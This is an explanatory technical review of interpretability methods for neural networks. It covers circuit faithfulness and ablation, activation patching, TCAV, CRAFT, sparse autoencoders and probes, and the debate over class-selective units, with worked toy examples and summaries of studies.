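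A circuit's faithfulness percentage also depends on how scores are averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit scores 3 and 0.3. Dividing the average scores gives a faithfulness of 80 percent, while averaging the two percentages gives 188 percent. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of gap on the IOI circuit, where a few prompts had values in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100 percent can therefore hide large errors in both directions. A circuit can also appear to outperform the full model because it leaves out heads that lower the score of the right answer.

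The correct circuit can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program instead of training. The program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One edge in the transformer carries only information about position, which is the same for every input of a given length. The edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces it with an identical value. Unit d in the toy network behaves the same way.

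Earlier work had tested three resampling-based search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, and none fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues tested edge-based versions of the same methods against the resample-ablation circuit, and all three recovered it perfectly. Seth and colleagues cite this research for a stronger conclusion, that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. A comparison of methods is therefore hard to interpret unless it states which ablation was used for the search and which for the evaluation.

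### Larger searches and sets of heads

Gradient methods still need forward and backward passes for every input, and the number of possible edges grows quickly when the units are learned features. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid interventions altogether. Their method, CircuitLasso, records activations once and predicts each unit from the units in earlier layers, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero:

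minimize ‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

X holds the recorded activations, A holds the weights between units, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weights that remain form the circuit. On 16 artificial networks with known circuits and on the IOI task, CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP and EAP-IG, and faster. But it finds statistical dependencies, and a unit can be easy to predict from earlier ones without affecting the output, as with unit c in the toy network. Yin and colleagues say they aim to find which components depend on which, not to measure the effect of each edge. CircuitLasso's circuits are therefore best treated as candidates to test by patching.

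Another question is whether an effect measured for one unit still holds after another has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show why patching one unit at a time may not answer it. Let unit A feed unit B, so that B normally takes the value b = ma + c, and let a₀ be A's clean value. Now add this term to any formula for the score:

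k · (a − a₀) · (b − ma − c)

When only A is patched, B adjusts and the last factor is zero. When only B is patched, A stays at a₀ and the middle factor is zero. Single-unit experiments therefore cannot determine k, which affects the result only when both units are patched. If the formula can be any polynomial up to degree three, the space of possible formulas has dimensions that single-unit patching misses: 30 percent of them with two units and 71 percent with five.

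These figures are for exactly linear connections. In 185 runs on three language models, single-unit patching always had some sensitivity to such terms, but in 171 runs the term was over ten times larger, in mean square, when the researchers patched both units. They also ran the missing test on the IOI circuit by changing an S-Inhibition head, then measuring the score with a later Name Mover head at its clean value and at a replacement value. In the median run, the Name Mover's effect changed by only 2.6 percent of its typical size. Kadu and colleagues call this result exploratory, but it suggests that the effect measured for the Name Mover alone roughly holds when the S-Inhibition head is also changed.

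Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested how well attributions predict the effect of changing whole sets of attention heads. They gave Pythia-410M, a language model with 384 heads, sequences of the symbols B and C. They measured how its preference between two answer words shifted when the counts changed from 50 B and 150 C to 150 B and 50 C. A head's attribution was the shift in how strongly its output directly favoured one word, and a set's attribution was the sum of its heads' attributions.

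This sum provably differs from the effect of ablating or patching the set by at most ε, where ε bounds how much the later layers and the final normalization change the direct contributions. The theorem does not guarantee that ε is small, so the sum needs checking by experiment.

Li and colleagues compared three ways to choose a set of heads: taking those with the largest attributions, taking those with the largest effects when patched one at a time, and building the set step by step while testing the heads jointly. They scored each set on removal (how much of the shift disappeared when they ablated the set) and recovery (how closely patching the set reproduced the shift, averaged over both directions). A perfect set scores 1 on each, for a total of 2.

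| Order of symbols | Heads in set | Attribution | Single-head patching | Joint testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B first | 1 | 1.880 | 1.865 | 1.880 |
| C first | 12 | 1.352 | 1.285 | 1.414 |
| Alternating | 3 | 1.765 | 1.695 | 1.830 |
| Random | about 7 | 1.611 | 1.520 | 1.689 |

Attribution scored close to joint testing and better than patching heads one at a time, even though single-head patching measures real effects. This may be partly because the researchers ranked heads by patching in only one direction, while the score counts both. Attribution was slightly better than joint testing at removal, but its recovery was 0.08 to 0.11 lower whenever the set had more than one head. A set chosen by attribution can therefore work well for switching a behaviour off but less well for reproducing it.

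The joint sets removed 66 to 92 percent of the shift, compared with 2 to 7 percent for random heads from the same layers. Li and colleagues also selected eight heads using only artificial symbol sequences with "yes" and "no" as the answer words, then ablated them while the model judged which of two claims had more supporting reports in ordinary English. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets from the same layers.

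## Features that are directions rather than neurons

A tool that ranks neurons one at a time can miss a concept that the network spreads over many of them. Suppose a "stripes" direction gives 100 neurons a weight of 0.1 each, and the zebra score is twice the layer's activation along that direction. If each neuron has a value of 0.5 on a picture, the activation along the direction is 5 and the score is 10, of which each neuron contributes 0.1. Ranking directions instead of neurons would replace 100 entries worth 1 percent each with a single entry that accounts for the whole score.

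Before ranking directions, an analyst has to find them, either by collecting examples of a named concept or by using an algorithm to extract candidates.

### Testing a concept chosen in advance

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", the analyst takes five steps:

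1. Collect pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures.
2. Record one layer's activations on both sets.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the stripes, is the concept vector v.
4. For each zebra picture, calculate the slope of the zebra score along v. This is the sum, over all neurons, of the score's gradient times the neuron's entry in v.
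5. Report the share of zebra pictures with a positive slope. This is the TCAV score.

If the gradient on one picture is (1, 2) and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), the slope is 0.6 · 1 + 0.8 · 2 = 2.2, so the picture counts as positive. If 80 of 100 zebra pictures count as positive, the TCAV score is 0.8.

A high score means little by itself, because even a meaningless vector can get one. If everything above the layer is linear, the gradient is the same for every picture, so any vector scores exactly 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore train the concept vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. An analyst can also replace the striped pictures with a second set of random ones. In the linear case, these random concepts score 1 in about half the runs, while a real concept should get nearly the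 same score in every run.

A vector that passes the test may still not represent the intended concept. If the striped pictures are close-up photographs of fabric and the random pictures are landscapes, the classifier may have learned to detect close-ups. The score also doesn't depend on the size of the slopes, so a slope of 0.001 counts as much as a slope of 10. Because it relies on a gradient, it can miss a concept whose effect has saturated. Captum implements TCAV.

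### Extracting concepts from one class

TCAV tests only concepts that someone has already thought of. CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and colleagues introduced in 2022, finds candidate concepts by factorizing a matrix of activations.

1. Take pictures that the network assigns to the class and cut them into smaller crops.
2. Record a layer's activations on each crop, as one row of a matrix A. The activations must not be negative, so a layer after a ReLU is suitable.
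3. Find two smaller matrices, U and W, with no negative entries, whose product is close to A.
4. Treat each row of W as a concept direction. The matching column of U gives the amount of that concept in each crop.

Suppose W has the rows (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3). A crop with activations (2, 5, 3) then contains 2 units of the first concept and 1 of the second. The analyst identifies a concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. If those crops seem to mix several concepts, CRAFT can repeat the factorization in an earlier layer to separate them.

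CRAFT ranks concepts by randomly reducing the amounts in U, running the upper layers on the result, and measuring how much of the variation in the class score involves each concept. In the toy network with the score 4 · max(a, b) + d, removing b alone has no effect, but CRAFT assigns b some importance because its random changes sometimes reduce a as well.

CRAFT requires the analyst to choose the number of concepts, and its directions describe only one class. The upper layers run on the product of U and W instead of the original activations, so the test omits anything the factorization misses. Xplique includes an implementation of CRAFT.

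### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions from activations on a large, varied dataset. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that it relies on sparsity, since any one sentence or image usually contains only a few concepts.

The SAE has two parts. An encoder turns the layer's activations h into a longer list z, with one activation per learned feature, and most of these are zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild h from z. In the simplest version,

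z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The W's are weights and the b's are constants, all learned in training. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, written d_i. The rebuilt activations ĥ are therefore the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant.

Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the feature activations:

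loss = ‖ĥ − h‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A larger λ leaves fewer features active, but the penalty also shrinks the activations of those that remain. Suppose only one feature is needed, at strength a, and its activation is z. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With a = 5 and λ = 1, the feature gets an activation of 4.5 instead of 5.

TopK SAEs have no such penalty and instead keep the k largest encoder outputs for each input, setting the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature, so the number of active features can vary from one input to the next. With a threshold of 2, an encoder output of 1.9 becomes 0, while 2.5 stays 2.5. BatchTopK is a compromise between the two that keeps the largest encoder outputs across a whole batch of inputs during training.

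The choice of k affects how reliably a feature appears. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For rare features, this share fell from 64.5 percent at k = 32 to 49.7 percent at k = 128, although reconstruction improved. The number of features in the SAE made little difference. Rare features often sat just above the cutoff, where a small change in wording let another feature overtake them. Of the cases nearest to the cutoff, 94 percent dropped out, compared with 0.6 percent of those farthest from it. Some rare features may also detect particular words, and those should disappear when the wording changes.

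SAEs also work on image models. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, a 2025 study, trained TopK SAEs on every layer of three vision transformers. People who did not know whether they were looking at a feature or a neuron found features easier to interpret in every layer. This held for both the researchers and 16 non-specialist raters. Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than those in early or late layers because some represented abstract things, such as the gap between two objects.

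### The effect of one feature on a class score

To measure what a feature does, an analyst can subtract its contribution from the layer's activations and run the layers above:

new activations = h − z_i · d_i

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) use this formula in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. The drop in the class score is the feature's effect. The formula leaves the rest of h unchanged, including the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, the part of the activations that the SAE failed to rebuild.

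Setting z_i to zero and giving the network the decoder's new output also removes the reconstruction error, so the resulting drop combines the effect of removing the feature with the effect of removing the error. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, and its SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), no constants, and an encoder that measures how far h extends along each direction. With k = 1 and h = (4, 3), the three outputs are 4, 3 and 4.8, so only the third feature stays active. The reconstruction is 4.8 · (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84), and the error is (1.12, −0.84).

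Let the class score be 2h₁ + h₂, which is 11 on this input.

| Activations given to the upper layers | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | |
| Original minus the feature | 1.4 | 9.6 |
| Reconstruction, nothing edited | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| Reconstruction with the feature removed | 0 | 11 |

The feature's effect is 9.6. The last row gives 11 because it includes a drop of 1.4 that occurs even when nobody edits a feature.

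For thousands of features, gradient times activation again gives a fast estimate:

estimated effect = z_i · (slope of the score along d_i)

This slope is what TCAV calculates, but along a learned direction. Here the slope is 2 · 0.6 + 1 · 0.8 = 2, and the estimate is 4.8 · 2 = 9.6, which is exact because the score is linear. In a vision transformer, a feature has an activation for every image patch, so the analyst adds up the estimates over the patches.

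*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* builds circuits from such estimates. The score was the class logit minus the average logit of all classes, and the reference value for each feature was its median activation. The reconstruction error remained as a separate node. Starting in the last layer, the researchers kept the features with the largest estimated effect on the class, then the features in the layer below with the largest estimated effect on those, and so on. They tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images and averaged faithfulness over several circuit sizes.

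| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected features, ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Selected features, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The neuron tests also used the corrected gradients, which reduce the noise common in vision transformers. Still, the comparison somewhat favours features, because a single feature can involve every neuron in the layer. Huang and colleagues caution that SAE features are not the only usable unit, citing recent work that traced circuits through language-model neurons.

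The effects of single features do not add up exactly. Ma and colleagues took the 16 most active features on each prompt, removed many random combinations of them, and measured how much of the change in behaviour the sum of the individual effects explained. On a subject-verb agreement task in the language model Mistral-7B, the sum left 2 percent of the variation unexplained, compared with 12 percent when the researchers replaced the features with random directions covering the same space. Adding up individual effects is a reasonable first estimate of what removing several features will do. The method was less reliable for predicting the effect of steering a model with combinations of features. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of combinations was 0.59, and rose to 0.78 when the predictions included interactions between pairs.

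### Splitting and absorption

The same concept can appear as one feature in a small SAE and as several in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A small SAE had one feature for base64, while a larger one had separate features for the letters, the digits and strings that encode readable text. If a decision depends on base64, the effect may be divided among these three features, so that each ranks lower than the single feature would.

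Absorption is harder to notice. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not activate on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" activated instead, and its direction included the information that the word starts with S.

The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, and the activations contain one unit of each. Two separate features would each have a value of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing diagonally between them rebuilds the same activations with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Limiting the number of active features has a similar effect, since merging uses one feature instead of two.

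In an image model, a "dog" feature might not activate on poodles because a "poodle" feature has absorbed that part of the concept. Removing the "dog" feature would then leave the score for poodle pictures unchanged, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the network recognizes poodles without any general concept of a dog. The feature's strongest examples would not reveal the gap, since they would all be dogs. A better check is to look for pictures that contain the concept but do not activate the feature.

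Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training nested sets of features, where the first few must reconstruct the activations without the rest. This tends to keep the early features general. Repeated training runs can also produce different features, which is another reason not to treat an SAE's features as the definitive list of those the network uses.

### Libraries and released features

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so most users start with a released one. Each SAE is trained for one point in one model, so it will not work on another layer or a different version of the model.

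| Resource | What it provides | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| SAELens | Code for training SAEs, and loading and analysing released ones | Language models |
| dictionary_learning | Training code for many SAE variants | Language models |
| Gemma Scope | Released JumpReLU SAEs | Gemma 2 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Released SAEs and transcoders | Gemma 3 |
| Neuronpedia | A website with examples and descriptions of features | Many open language models |
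| circuit-tracer | Graphs of how features affect each other and the output | Language models with released transcoders |
| Prisma | Hooks, training code and released SAEs | Vision and video transformers |

Google DeepMind released the first Gemma Scope in 2024 and its successor, which covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in December 2025. Transcoders resemble SAEs, but they predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activations. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme released circuit-tracer in 2025. It can follow effects from one feature to the next because a transcoder stands in for the layer's calculation. Users can explore the resulting graphs on Neuronpedia.

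Neuronpedia was still in use in late 2026, when Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) published an interactive demo there of a newer method for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers. Neuronpedia's feature descriptions are useful for a first look, but language models wrote many of them, and some are wrong. One feature is described as "names of researchers and scientific authors", but it can pick out Italian subjects almost perfectly.

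For image classifiers, *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match. It reports support for more than 75 vision and video models and over 80 released sets of SAE weights for the base versions of CLIP and DINO. The library uses the same naming and hooks as TransformerLens. Its SAEs expand 768 activations into 49,152 features. They were trained on ImageNet, so someone with medical scans should check how well they reconstruct the activations on those scans.

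Vision SAEs can also need many more active features than language SAEs. In CLIP, Joseph and colleagues counted more than 500 per image patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token in the small GPT-2 model. Their TopK SAEs with k = 64 and k = 128 still had features that responded to unrelated things. One possible reason is that this CLIP model divides a picture into only about 50 patches, so each must hold a lot of information. They also found that replacing some layers' activations with the SAE's reconstruction improved the model's performance. Dropping the reconstruction error can therefore improve or worsen performance, which is another reason to keep it when measuring a single feature.

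### SAE features against plain probes

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, their features should make good inputs for a classifier, especially when training data are scarce or misleading. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They recorded activations at the last token in layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B and used SAEs from Gemma Scope. Each SAE-based classifier used the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes.

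To avoid unfairly comparing the best of many SAE probes with a single ordinary probe, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and picks whichever does best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the practitioner's test results improved. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

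Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes under harder conditions, with as few as two training examples, classes making up as little as 5 percent of the data, or up to half the labels wrong. The probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings. They also often did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase.

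A weak baseline could make SAEs look better than they were. Using only the last token, SAE probes beat the standard methods on 2.2 percent of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over the whole text raised this to 19.6 percent in a test on 60 datasets. But when the researchers also let the ordinary probes combine information from all tokens, the figure fell to 8.7 percent. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

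Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 on one practical task, detecting prompts in which the user wants to cause harm. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safety training. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

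Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect even on the new prompts. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data, while one using about 20 features fit it well but did noticeably worse on the new prompts. The team suspected that Gemma Scope lacked features for conversations, so it trained the SAEs further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

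The two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both and both relied mainly on Gemma Scope. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with SAEs from another group. They also compared eight types of SAE and found that newer ones were slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

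Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that the two studies tested SAEs on the wrong use. In both, the researchers knew the concept in advance and had labelled examples of it. An ordinary probe can then search the original activations, while an SAE probe uses a reconstruction that contains less information. Peng and colleagues expect SAEs to be most useful when researchers are looking for concepts they don't already know.

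One of their examples is a study of which news headlines attract the most readers. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected features that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or asking a language model directly. In another example, researchers found that a language model's feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line of a poem, which would end with that word. They confirmed by intervention that the model was planning the rhyme. Errors in an SAE matter less in this kind of work because researchers can test a concept without the SAE once a feature has suggested it.

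Someone who wants to know whether stripes affect the zebra score can use TCAV or a probe. But people usually use a feature ranking when they have no idea what affects the score and need a list of candidates.

However, researchers also need baselines when they use SAEs for discovery. Both teams found SAE features useful for spotting flaws in their datasets. For example, a feature that separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing responded mainly to full stops, and more of the ChatGPT texts in that dataset ended with one. But Kantamneni and colleagues found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe over other text and seeing what activated it. Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found theirs without SAEs too, given more time.

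Commenters on the Google DeepMind post questioned whether the probing task was a fair test. Marks, who co-wrote earlier work on circuits of SAE features, argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalize better, so the results are evidence about this use of interpretability more than about SAEs. Marks thought a fairer test would let a person read the features and exclude the irrelevant ones. Another commenter pointed out that a model's own concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the labels, and suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. That would be closer to finding what drives a decision, because it would explain the model's output rather than a human label.

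Smith and colleagues made research on SAEs a lower priority, though they did not call SAEs useless. In December 2025, the same team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving specific safety problems. Work on SAEs continued elsewhere. In *Circuits Updates*, for instance, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) presented a version that works on averages over whole conversation turns.

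Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team long focused mainly on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates more on research likely to help AI safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

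## When the kinds of evidence disagree

In the toy network, unit c was active only on the class, but removing it changed nothing. Researchers have argued since 2018 about how often real units behave like c and which rankings to trust when recordings, attributions and interventions identify different units.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues calculated the class selectivity index of units in three image classifiers. They then set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much this raised the test loss, an error measure averaged over all test images. The classifiers were a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

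Selective units were no more important than others. On the digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing a selective channel tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, too, selective channels were no more important than others. Mutual information predicted the damage no better than selectivity did.

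Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may harm a network, and that studying networks through such units may be misleading. They measured selectivity for whole classes, and noted that the result might therefore not apply to units that respond to a feature such as stripes.

### Losses for a particular class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but recorded accuracy separately for each class. One of their networks was an AlexNet that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of place, and one channel in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing that channel lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

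Such losses barely change the average because it covers 365 classes. The youth hostel and bedroom classes lost 38 points combined, which lowers the average by only 0.1 points. A few other classes did slightly better without the channel, which offsets some of the loss.

For more than half of the channels in that layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The largest drop across 365 classes will usually be above zero by chance, even for a channel that does nothing, so Zhou and colleagues also randomly rotated the layer's activations and removed the resulting directions one at a time. The worst-hit classes lost less accuracy than they did when real channels were removed, so picking the largest drop does not fully explain the damage.

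Removing more selective channels did less damage to overall accuracy, in agreement with Morcos and colleagues, but more damage to accuracy on the worst-hit class. Selectivity was less reliable for identifying that class. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict it from a channel's selectivity for every class. On copies of the network not used in training, the classifier was right 38 percent of the time. That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, but someone who assumes that a channel matters most to the class it responds to will often be wrong.

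The researchers also removed channels in groups, each time adding the channel whose removal most reduced performance on a chosen class. Removing five channels lowered performance on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups made almost no difference. Using the same images to choose the channels and measure the effect can exaggerate such figures.

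Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this problem by ranking channels on training images and testing groups of them on new images. They used a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 kinds of place, with 512 channels in its last convolutional layer. For each class, they ranked the channels by how much removing each one alone reduced the network's ability to tell that class from the others. The four most important channels for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

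| Channels removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" against the rest (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Across all 365 classes, removing a class's top 20 channels left an average accuracy of 53.0 percent, close to chance. Removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by an average of only 3.6 points. But the channels are not exclusive to one class. Losing "ski resort" completely could lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points, but it fell by 0.7, so other classes must have lost accuracy too. Bau and colleagues also found that the channels that matter to many classes match labelled concepts better than those that matter to one class or none.

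This experiment shows that a small group of channels can account for most of a layer's contribution to one class, and that looking at what those channels respond to can then explain their contribution. It does not show that selectivity identifies the important channels, because they were ranked by the effect of removing them.

### Redundancy and depth

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) offered another explanation for the weak link between a neuron's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it. They removed growing groups of neurons from fully connected networks to account for redundancy.

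One study ranked the neurons of a digit classifier by how much information each carried about the class. When all the neurons were ranked together, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing random ones. When each layer was ranked separately, the relationship generally reversed, and removing the most informative neurons did the most damage. Neurons in later layers tend to be more selective but also more redundant, while early neurons detect general patterns that all later layers rely on.

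Suppose three neurons in the first layer have selectivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5, 6 and 7 points respectively. Three neurons in the second layer have selectivities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1, 2 and 3 points. Within each layer, the more selective neurons matter more, but in the combined list, the three least selective neurons matter most. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it is a good reason to rank units one layer at a time.

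It can't fully explain the earlier results, because Morcos and colleagues still found a negative correlation within the early layers of their CIFAR-10 network. That network used batch normalization. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship, both in networks trained with batch normalization and in networks that used a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, instead of the ReLU.

Redundancy can hide a unit's role. In one layer of 500 neurons in a CIFAR-10 network, about 250 of the most informative neurons were removed before the network lost its ability to classify. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough to keep its full accuracy.

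A neuron can also affect a network's decisions without being selective. For example, a class might be present when exactly one of two on/off neurons is on. Each neuron is on equally often with and without the class, so its selectivity is zero, but fixing either one at zero reduces the network's accuracy to chance. Ranking neurons by response would put both at the bottom of the list.

### Changing selectivity during training

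Ablation shows what happens when a unit disappears from a network that learned to work with it. It cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. *Selectivity considered harmful* tested this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = usual classification error − α · (average selectivity of the units)

A negative α discourages selectivity, and a positive one encourages it. In a ResNet18 trained on a small version of ImageNet, discouraging selectivity reduced its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 percent. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, the network was about as accurate as normal. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not change accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every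 network, even when α was small.

A network penalized for selectivity in single channels could keep the same selectivity in directions that combine several channels. To check for this, the researchers searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell, so the network had not simply moved its selectivity into combinations, although the maximum barely changed in the last two convolutional layers.

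Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, later found that the effect of discouraging class selectivity depends on when in training it begins. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training data, then fell back in the early and middle layers. Discouraging it in those layers from the beginning made the final network significantly worse, while doing so only after five passes had little effect. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the selective channels left in those layers are remnants of an early stage of training when they were useful.

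In the last block of layers, selectivity stayed high, and removing the most selective channels did more damage than removing random ones. The opposite was true in the early and middle layers. Selectivity is therefore a more reasonable way to find candidate channels near the output than elsewhere.

Much of the disagreement disappears once each claim specifies what the network would lose without a given unit, and under what conditions. A channel can be almost irrelevant to average accuracy, essential for recognizing bedrooms, and replaceable if the network is trained differently. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, show how to write a claim that an experiment could refute. Their example is that removing neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on pictures of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. "Feature-selective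 neurons are the foundation of the network" offers no such prediction to test. They would test the curves claim against a rival hypothesis, that removing a "curves" direction spread over many neurons does more damage than removing single neurons.

### What recorded activations cannot determine

The dispute over selectivity was about experiments, but in October 2026 Guo, Li and Chen approached the same problem with a proof in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Researchers often choose SAE features by how closely their activations track a behaviour, then either remove the features or steer with them by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations. Guo and colleagues asked whether any score of how closely a feature tracks a behaviour can determine the effect of removing that feature or steering with it.

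Recorded activations generally cannot show how changing a neuron would affect a model's score. Suppose a layer has two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and two prompts produce the activations (1, 0) and (3, 0), with scores of 1 and 3. The later layers might compute the score as h₁ or as h₁ + 5h₂. Both formulas give the right scores because h₂ is zero on both prompts, so any correlation, class average or probe based on these recordings is the same for both. But raising h₂ by 1 leaves the score unchanged under the first formula and raises it by 5 under the second. If the formula were h₁ − 5h₂, which also fits the recordings, the score would fall by 5.

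The general proof uses the same trick. Let F be the true score as a function of the activations, x₁ an observed set of activations, and v a direction of length 1 at right angles to every difference between observed activations. Then for any number t, the function

F_t(x) = F(x) + t · v · (x − x₁)

agrees with F on everything observed, because the added term is zero there. Steering by an amount ε along v changes the score by an extra εt. Since t can be any number, the observations fix neither the size of the effect nor its sign.

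The proof applies only if the intervention moves the activations in a direction in which the observed activations never varied. This was nearly always true in Guo and colleagues' experiments. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, so each group had at most 11 prompts. Eleven points can vary in at most ten independent directions, but the activations had far more dimensions. Almost all of the change from a typical steering edit was outside the observed directions. A larger and more varied set of prompts would cover more directions, so the proof doesn't rule out learning something about interventions from recordings. An analyst who has the model's weights can also avoid the problem, because a backward pass gives the slope in every direction.

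### Why a probe's prediction goes wrong

A correlation does not predict how much the score will change, so Guo and colleagues used a linear probe to predict this from the recordings. The probe fits a straight line to the score as a function of a feature's strength at the last token. Multiplying the line's slope by the size of the edit gives the predicted effect. They compared this prediction with the gradient-based estimate used in attribution patching, and proved that the difference between the two estimates always splits into three parts.

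- Curvature. The probe draws one line through scores from different prompts, while the gradient is the slope at each prompt. The two can differ whenever the score is not a linear function of the activations.
- Things that change together. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, and only the second affects the score. A probe on the first neuron has a slope of 1, but changing that neuron alone has no effect. Unit c in the toy network is such a case. This part also includes edits at tokens that the probe doesn't read.
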